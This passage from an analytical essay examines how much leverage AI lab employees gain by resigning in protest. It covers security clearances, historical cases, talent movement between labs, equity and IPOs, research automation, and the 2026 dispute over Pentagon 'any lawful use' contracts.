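But a clearance also gives an engineer a reason to prefer employers that do classified work. Her access ends when she leaves, but if another such employer hires her within about two years, it can usually have her clearance reinstated without starting the process again. A lab that does no classified work can't sponsor her, so if she goes there her clearance lapses and she loses any higher pay it might have brought. When another company signs a classified contract, she gains a place to use her clearance but has one fewer employer where she could avoid the work.

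The government can also withdraw a clearance, and courts rarely question its reasons. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the merits of a decision to deny one. Federal rules forbid officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but the employee has to prove her case largely within the government.

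Revoking a worker's security clearance can also affect her next employer. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election as head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, and he resigned a week later. A company that depends on classified contracts might hesitate to hire a prominent critic of the government. Rival labs are therefore less of a refuge for known protesters when all the labs do classified work.

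### A lifelong duty to submit writings

Everyone who receives classified access signs an agreement not to disclose what they learn, and leaving the job doesn't end it. Some must also let the government review what they write before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, agreed to this when he joined the agency in 1968. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled six to three that he had to hand over all his earnings from the book.

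Snepp lost his earnings for skipping the review, not for revealing a secret, so the decision matters to anyone who plans to explain a resignation. People with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence sign a form that commits them to lifelong review. The Defense Department also expects current and former staff and contractors to submit writings about its work. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former officials who called the reviews slow and arbitrary.

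Most engineers at a lab with a military contract never sign the nondisclosure forms that come with a security clearance, because they build the model before the military installs it on a classified network. They are free to object to the contract in public, but they don't know how the military uses the model. The few colleagues with clearances may know. They can raise concerns with an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can't put the details in an open letter.

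### Rotblat and Oppenheimer

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. He could not have joined a rival bomb project in good conscience, but he had come with a British team and could go back to the University of Liverpool.

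Rotblat wrote in a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that security officers then produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false. They let him leave on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and the agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He also wrote that a box of his papers disappeared on his journey home.

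Rotblat's departure on Christmas Eve 1944 had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. Because of the secrecy, it couldn't prompt others to follow. He recalled that some of his colleagues shared his unease, but that a number of them feared for their careers or preferred to wait until the war with Japan was over. We can't know whether an open resignation would have led them to quit. Rotblat had more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

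Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that Rotblat left, tried to change policy from inside. In 1949, as an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and, after a hearing, voted four to one the following June not to restore it. The case centred on his past associations with communists and whether he had been truthful to security officers. The hearing board found him loyal, but its majority also counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him.

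Oppenheimer's consulting contract would have expired the day after the Atomic Energy Commission voted to deny him a clearance. The commission could have stopped taking his advice by not renewing the contract, so the decision mainly affected his reputation and, probably, the willingness of other advisers to disagree. He remained head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but without a clearance he could no longer see the information he needed to argue about weapons policy in detail. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022 because of flaws in the process.

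### Resigning from the government

Government employees who object to a policy have no rival employer that does the same work. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, built a mathematical model of how officials respond when a president imposes policies from the centre. In the model, officials who care about policy put in less effort, and some quit to avoid taking part in policies they dislike.

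In the model, moderates are the most likely to leave. In a simplified example, presidents from two opposed parties alternate. A committed supporter of the party out of power loses 3 by serving under the current president but expects to gain 5 by shaping policy under the next one, so she stays. A moderate dislikes what both presidents do and loses 2 in each term, so almost any decent outside job is better. A third official, who doesn't care about policy and does little work, has no reason to leave. After a few changes of president, the moderates have left, while the committed partisans and the officials who do little work remain.

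These resignations harm the government, but in the model they don't restrain the president. Presidents still have strong reasons to impose their policies despite the lost effort and expertise. The agency doesn't necessarily become easier to direct, either. The idlers won't resist, but they won't achieve much, and the committed opponents who remain may obstruct the president from inside. Hirschman expected people with nowhere else to go to fight especially hard, and The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) applied this point to federal staff.

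An AI lab has no election every four years that might reverse its policies, so a committed objector there has less reason to wait. Someone who objects only to how the current administration might use a military model could still decide to wait for the next administration.

A president may want people to quit. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the office that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had taken over, and wrote that they wouldn't use their skills to compromise government systems. Musk replied that they would otherwise have been fired. By then the administration was offering federal employees months of pay to resign, and about 154,000 eventually accepted. According to a list kept by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, nearly all the members of the Fulbright scholarship board resigned in June 2025 over what they called political meddling in the awards. The president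 appoints that board, so he could then choose their successors.

Resignations had some effect in a case where a court had to approve the government's request. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, while keeping the option to bring them back. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned instead, and at least six other prosecutors also left. The department's leaders told a group of lawyers in Washington to find someone who would sign the request to dismiss the charges, and one of them did, reportedly to protect the others. But Sassoon's letter had publicly described what she saw as a bargain between the mayor and the administration. The judge dismissed the charges permanently, so the administration couldn't use them to pressure Adams.

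Officials who leave can also keep working on the same issues. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a study presented in April 2026, used LinkedIn profiles to follow federal employees who left around changes of president. Those motivated by policy went disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy from outside government.

### Freedom to move and freedom to speak

A noncompete makes an employee's threat to leave for a rival less believable, so managers have less reason to give way. A ban on criticism doesn't make leaving harder, but it keeps colleagues and the public from learning why she left. California largely prevents labs from restricting moves to rivals but leaves them considerable room to buy silence. In London, DeepMind has been able to restrict both moves and criticism by contract.

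Classified work also limits an engineer's job options and what she can say after she quits. Her security clearance is useful only at employers that do similar work, and her duty of secrecy still applies in every later job. No lab can release its staff from the government's rules.

Once rival labs share a policy, employees who object to it depend mostly on their freedom to speak. An engineer in California can resign over "any lawful use" terms and explain publicly why they are too broad. But if her objection comes from something she saw on a classified network, she may have to leave out the strongest part of her case.

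## What a departure costs a lab

In the earlier example of a lab with 20 objectors, the lab's loss was 4 when an ordinary researcher left and 44 when an exceptionally productive one did. Those numbers were invented, but labs have hired enough of one another's staff since 2025 that we can look for real ones.

Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, whose work on DeepMind's protein-prediction system, AlphaFold, had won him a share of the 2024 chemistry Nobel, moved to Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*. Stock markets were falling worldwide around the same time, so the departures probably account for only part of the drop.

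### Who moved where

The British firm Zeki Data uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's finding that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still growing, but it hired only about two people for each one who left, down from 12 in the spring of 2023.

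The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention more directly. It counted how many of the people each lab hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
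|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |

A fast-growing lab hires many people per departure even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate, so the first column exaggerates the differences in how often staff leave. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew in 2025 at the yearly rates in the table, departures equaled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and 21% of OpenAI's. That is a threefold gap, while the gap in hires per departure is nearly fourfold.

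SignalFire also found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way. Part of that difference comes from DeepMind's larger size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone was equally likely to switch, five would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to DeepMind.

### How many left over policy

Neither firm recorded why people moved, but the timing suggests that military contracts explain few of the moves. Google signed its Pentagon deal in April 2026, about two-thirds of the way through the year that Zeki examined. SignalFire's 2025 figures already showed engineers moving from DeepMind to Anthropic, well before Anthropic's refusal gave objectors a reason to go there. And Shazeer moved to a lab that had accepted similar terms.

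Current and former DeepMind staff gave other reasons for the departures in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026): aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, exhaustion from 60-hour weeks and a rush to join labs before they went public. Many employees had barely noticed the Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who resigned over it, is the clearest exception among the departures in these reports.

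Shazeer and Jumper haven't publicly explained their moves. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that money was the main reason and suspects that he saw better scientific prospects at Anthropic. DeepMind had also begun to delay some publications by six months to keep ideas from competitors, which annoyed people who had joined to do open research. That dispute was about company policy, but not about military work or safety.

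Some researchers leave because they think their employer is too cautious. Shazeer left Google in 2021, frustrated that it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Resignations like his push a lab to move faster, so they offset any slowing effect that other resignations have on the AI race.

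Labs mostly respond to the threat of departures with money. Google gave some DeepMind staff large retention bonuses and shares that vested sooner than usual. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* recounts that when Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to rivals' researchers in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because he thought it unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Both responses make sense when people are leaving for better pay, but neither gives an objector what she wants.

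### Ten departures or a hundred

Turner thought losing ten stars might hurt Google more than losing 100 ordinary research engineers. Others in the industry also believe a few people do most of the important work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished AI technologist saying that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers still earned $5 million or more a year. The offers of hundreds of millions came later. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers know which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and can recruit other good scientists.

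Research on scientists in general supports the idea. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) found roughly tenfold differences in productivity, and a power law among the most productive. Under a power law, the share of people whose productivity exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−a), where a smaller exponent a means that fewer people account for more of the total. If a whole lab followed this pattern, the most productive fraction q of its researchers would contribute

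share of output = q^(1 − 1/a)

In a lab of 1,000 researchers, the top ten are 1% of the staff. If the exponent a is 2, they contribute 10% of the output, as much as 100 average colleagues, which matches Turner's ratio. If a is 3, they contribute 4.6%, as much as 46 colleagues. The right exponent for an AI lab is unknown, so Turner's guess is plausible but could easily be off by a factor of two.

How much a departure hurts a lab also depends on more than the leaver's productivity. Former colleagues keep her code and remember much of what she taught them, which reduces the harm. But stars rarely leave alone. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind, though the company had already moved most of the 29 to other projects, so the departures may have hurt it less than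 the authors' fame suggests.

If a lab depends mainly on a few top researchers, whether resignations restrain it depends on the consciences of those few. Suppose one researcher in ten objects to a contract strongly enough to leave. A lab of 1,000 researchers can expect about 100 resignations. But if its ten stars are as likely to object as anyone else, there is about a 35% chance that all ten stay, and only about a one in 600 chance that five or more leave. A lab could therefore sign a widely disliked contract and keep nearly everyone it can't replace.

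### Google's models after the departures

Gemini's slump began before Shazeer and Jumper left, so their departures can't have started it. Gemini 3 had beaten its rivals in late 2025, but by June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five. In May, Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for the following month. It missed that date and another in July, and the model never came out. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google's neglect of coding caused the delays, and one of them traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale contributed, according to *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), and the departures could have made morale worse.

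Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left Google on 5 August, and SemiAnalysis concluded in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Gemini had peaked. Eight weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of model ability and scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on a revised index on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks and ranked third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

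Benchmarks can overstate how good a model is. Mills (2026) noted in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that some Google employees reportedly found Argon disappointing in internal tests, though the company told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Even so, Turner had thought Gemini might be in shambles, and three months after Dean left it plainly was not.

The recovery is weaker evidence that Google can do without its stars. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean resigned, so the people who left may have done much of their work on it already, in which case the loss would show up in the next generation of models. Google also changed other things at the same time. Cai (2026) reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging key staff since the spring to concentrate on Gemini. The technology writer Siegler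 suggested that the departures might help Gemini. We don't know how good the model would have been if everyone had stayed.

Google can probably absorb losses better than its rivals because it has its own chips, a large cloud business and products with billions of users. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well without the best model, but that the contest is close to existential for OpenAI and Anthropic. The same ten resignations might therefore influence Anthropic's managers more than Google's.

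### Starting a new company

A famous researcher whose potential employers have all signed the same contract can start a company with different rules. Investors have made this much easier. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Ordinary engineers can't do the same, though a few can join a founder they know.

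Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They promised to make safe superintelligence their first and only product and to avoid the commercial pressure of selling others before it. Investors gave them $1 billion within three months and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. For at least its first year and a half, the company kept to its plan and sold nothing. But in a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said it might release its technology more gradually. By then, its chief executive, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta.

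Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025, promising to share research openly and build AI that people could adapt to their own purposes. The company raised about $2 billion that summer at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a product. Its first product, released in October, let customers retrain openly available models, in line with that promise. But several key employees returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said the role was harming her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors.

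Both companies behaved differently from the large labs for a while, so a new company can be a real alternative. But their founders promised a different way of building AI, so someone who objects to building superintelligence at all would hardly be better off at Safe Superintelligence. New companies also depend on the firms they compete with. Google's parent, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia both invested in Safe Superintelligence, and AI start-ups generally rent computing power from a handful of cloud companies. If those suppliers adopted a common policy, they could pressure a start-up to accept it, much as the Pentagon pressured the labs to accept its terms.

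A large lab can also pay a fortune to rehire researchers who left to start companies, as Google did with Shazeer. It can do this without necessarily changing anything they objected to.

### Unvested shares and stock-market listings

Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest in stages over several years, and someone who leaves usually loses the unvested ones. In an earlier example, an engineer came out $50,000 ahead, by her own valuation, when she moved to a lab without a military contract. Suppose she also has $200,000 in shares that vest at the end of the year, and the other lab won't replace them. She would end the year $150,000 worse off if she left now, so she waits, and her manager knows she will. If her lab grants her new shares each year, she may never reach a point where leaving makes her better off.

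Rival labs often compensate new recruits for the shares they give up, but a university or charity can't. Unvested shares therefore do little to keep a researcher who can move to another lab, but they give an objector a much stronger reason to stay if every lab has adopted the same policy and she would have to leave the industry. Google's faster vesting makes its pay more attractive, but it also means the shares stop tying a researcher to the company sooner.

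Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. Before a listing, the prospect of one attracts staff and encourages them to stay. Afterwards, those who can sell vested shares may be able to live without a salary, which makes their threats to resign more credible. On the day of the listing, The Information's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. OpenAI's staff will probably wait longer, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its listing in 2027.

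Owning valuable shares may also make employees less willing to threaten their employer. An employee with $44 million in Anthropic stock loses $440,000 if her protest lowers the price by 1%. Amodei has reportedly worried about new recruits who come for the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy.

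Anthropic's staff have another reason to stay. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, created a class of employee shares that carry votes on a few matters and have no financial value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Someone who resigns in protest would presumably give up that vote.

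### When AI does the research

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic Discloses That Claude Wrote Over 90% of Its Code* (金融界, 2026). Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but a lab whose models do this much of the work may need its researchers less than it used to.

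Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who spend a fifth of their time deciding what to do and the rest doing it. Claude then takes over carrying out all their decisions. If the lab wants only as much research as before, 20 people can direct it, and the other 80 could resign without slowing it down. If the lab has enough good ideas and computing power to keep all 100 busy directing, it does five times as much research, and it loses five times as much research as before when one of them resigns. Automation can make a researcher dispensable or far more valuable, depending on whether the lab runs out of useful work.

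Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. People mostly decided what to do, and Claude mostly decided how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Hiring across the technology industry has also shifted towards experienced people. SignalFire (2026) found that large technology companies hired 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019 but only 11% fewer engineers overall, and that their top engineers now earned at least as much as directors. Leverage may therefore be moving from junior to senior staff.

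The senior engineers' advantage may not last, because Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do. Anthropic tested Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research projects. It held up against the human researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a lab can eventually hand these decisions to AI as well, it will need little more than computing power to replace someone who resigns.

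How much a lab loses when a researcher leaves depends on what else it needs computing power for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a lab that divides research tasks between people and copies of its AI to get the most research done. If a researcher resigned, the lab would give her tasks to the AI, provided the AI could do them. But experiments also need computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily computing power can replace researchers, and its answer depends on how it models experiments. In its basic version, the mix of researchers and computing power that a lab needs doesn't change as models grow. An alternative version counts how many experiments the lab can run at close to full scale, so larger models use more computing power per experiment. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra researchers,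 human or AI, add little, and losing one sets the lab back less than her talent would suggest.

Some researchers expect their bargaining power to end soon. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a spring 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the threat "we could leave" works only while a departure causes a problem the lab can't otherwise solve. It estimated that automation would end safety researchers' scarcity in perhaps 12 to 18 months. One reader replied that if labs pay for safety work only to please the star researchers who make models more capable, safety researchers never had leverage of their own. In that case, automating safety research would change little until AI could replace the stars as well. Another reader disagreed that safety researchers have no leverage.

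Fear of automation may change how people use their leverage. According to Axios, some researchers think their expertise will command a premium for only a short time. That gives them a reason to press their demands now, but perhaps also a reason to take the highest offer while it lasts and not push for policy changes.

Labs could find out fairly easily whether automation is making researchers harder or easier to replace. They could compare how long projects stall after a resignation now and in 2024, looking separately at people who choose research directions and people who mainly carry them out. Resignations are an imperfect test, since people often leave projects already going badly. Parental leave and sudden illness would be better tests, because they take people away for reasons unrelated to the work. If teams that use Claude heavily lose little when a senior researcher is away for three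 months, she has become easier to replace.

Outsiders have to judge how much a departure hurts a lab from its hiring and pay. If labs need fewer people, they will probably hire less and stop making large counteroffers to employees who threaten to leave. If the people who direct the work are becoming harder to replace, their pay will probably pull further ahead of everyone else's. In 2025, Anthropic was still hiring 22 people for each one who left, but Claude's share of its research rose mostly after that, so figures for late 2026 and 2027, broken down by seniority, would be much more informative.

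## Google and military AI in 2018 and 2026

Google's staff have held two large protests against military uses of the company's AI. Google gave way within three months in 2018, but in 2026 it signed the disputed contract anyway. Its rivals had accepted similar terms by then, which could explain why the later protest failed, though much else had also changed at Google and in Washington.

### Project Maven

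The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts get through the video from 1,100 drones. Google won part of the work that September through another contractor, ECS Federal, and kept quiet about it. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018.

About 4,000 employees signed an open letter telling Google to stay out of "the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, as The Intercept reported. A week later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

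Losing a dozen people can hardly have affected Google's output, since its parent company, Alphabet, added almost 19,000 employees that year. The resignations mattered more because they drew attention and suggested that other signatories might leave too. If one signatory in ten had followed, Google would have lost 400 people, probably including some of the AI specialists it most wanted to keep. According to Gizmodo, Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

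Giving way also required fairly little of Google. It could finish the work and let the contract lapse without breaking it. Executives had described it to staff as a $9 million deal but expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google didn't promise to turn down other military work.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for US intelligence agencies, took over much of it. In February 2024 the military used Maven's software to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg. The ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to almost $1.3 billion a year later.

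Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven was enough, at least for a while, for an engineer who only wanted no part in drone targeting, but not for one who wanted the targeting to stop. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, though it is hard to say by how much.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. By 2022 it had returned to military cloud work, sharing a contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

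Even in 2018, engineers who objected to military work were unlikely to avoid it by moving to Amazon or Microsoft, which both publicly defended selling technology to the military that autumn. But the engineers could choose among many other technology companies, few of which had military contracts.

### How the labs came to accept the same terms

OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles for Google that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. His 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google had barred military use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that Google's principles hadn't really changed, because the company still required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies in *Why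 I left Google DeepMind* that a promise to weigh each case commits Google to nothing in advance.

Anthropic had also been working for the military. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company was therefore never an alternative for someone who objected to all military work. It differed from its rivals on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

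In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military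 contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day, after publicly supporting the limits Anthropic had defended. Some of its staff objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, so customers evidently knew of a rival to switch to. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. Nolan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said he would renegotiate parts of it.

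Elon Musk's xAI accepted the terms too. News of Google's contract came out on 27 April. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It also states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, Google has no power under the contract to veto lawful uses. On 1 May the Pentagon named the eight companies it had signed up for its classified networks.

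Pressure from a single customer probably mattered more than competition for the contracts. The suppliers all accepted wording that Hegseth had ordered in January, and he had used other companies' willingness as leverage against Anthropic.

### An appeal to both companies at once

In late February, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in, and they asked their leaders to refuse together.

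This was close to the earlier game between two labs, in which each might sign only because it expected the other to. It helps in that game if each lab learns that the other would rather refuse. But the letter showed what staff wanted, while the decision depended on what the other company's managers would do. OpenAI's managers announced their deal on Friday of the same week.

Some OpenAI and Google employees went further and filed an *amicus brief*, a submission from outsiders to a lawsuit, in support of their competitor Anthropic. They signed it in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defending Anthropic's freedom to refuse was also their best chance of having somewhere else to work.

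### The blacklisting in court

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each blacklisting in a different court. It has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She found their behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a risk, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". By April the government was discussing how it could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin also said the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

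On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November the court hadn't decided whether to rehear it, according to Morse.

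The outcome affects employees at other labs. The more the government can punish a lab for refusing, the greater the losses its staff must threaten to get it to refuse, as in the earlier example with a government penalty.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It still went public in November at a price that made many of its employees rich. A lab facing the same choice now knows that a company can survive the punishment, which Google's managers couldn't have known in April.

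### Turner's bet on one person

Turner's campaign at Google began with immigration enforcement. After federal immigration officers killed two people in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to their agencies. He wrote to Jeff Dean, who had publicly criticised those agencies. Dean suggested that he email Hassabis, Sundar Pichai and the head of Google's cloud business. None of the three replied.

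When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner turned to Google's negotiations. He posted a call to support Anthropic in a DeepMind discussion channel, then privately approached the more than 125 people who reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same lines. The decision was Pichai's, but Turner thought Pichai would listen to Dean and that Dean would be bolder if he knew colleagues supported him.

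Several senior employees also indicated that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai, but Turner was careful not to rely on them. If the plan needed several people to threaten to quit, Google could offer each a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. A few might accept, and the rest would then doubt that their own departures could change anything, much like the participants in the experiments with mice and charity donations. A person whose departure would be enough on its own doesn't have this problem, but the plan then depends on that one person being willing to act.

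Dean seemed a good candidate because, unlike Google's other top executives, he signed the brief supporting Anthropic in March. Turner had lunch with him on 17 March and suggested that he lead a new body to review military contracts. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private, and there is no public account of what Dean told Pichai.

Turner had designed his proposal to be easy for Google to accept. It required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. It allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence work. Google's cloud business would hold two of the review body's seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days.

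On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who were enthusiastic but said that an answer would take months. He reminded the senior staff that the Pentagon's deadline was 8 July and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They didn't reply, and Google signed a few weeks later, although senior managers had told him throughout March that it would not.

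This is roughly what the game by Clark, Golder and Golder predicts for someone whose departure would do the employer little harm. Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists, and Google could safely ignore him. Experts in military law had praised his proposal, but that didn't give managers a reason to answer it.

His campaign is a weaker test of whether a star can change a company's policy. To test that, we would need to know that Dean threatened to leave and how Pichai responded. Turner thinks Dean never made the threat, and if so, Dean's leverage went untested. Turner, who had little leverage himself, failed to persuade Dean to use his.

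Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his contract terms. Even if Dean had persuaded Pichai to insist on them, the best result would have been for Google to turn down the contract, leaving the work to xAI and others.

### Dean's departure

Dean left in August, more than three months after Google signed. According to a news report that Turner quotes, Pichai had tried over several meetings to persuade him and his three co-founders to stay. The report said they left for the fun and freedom of a start-up.

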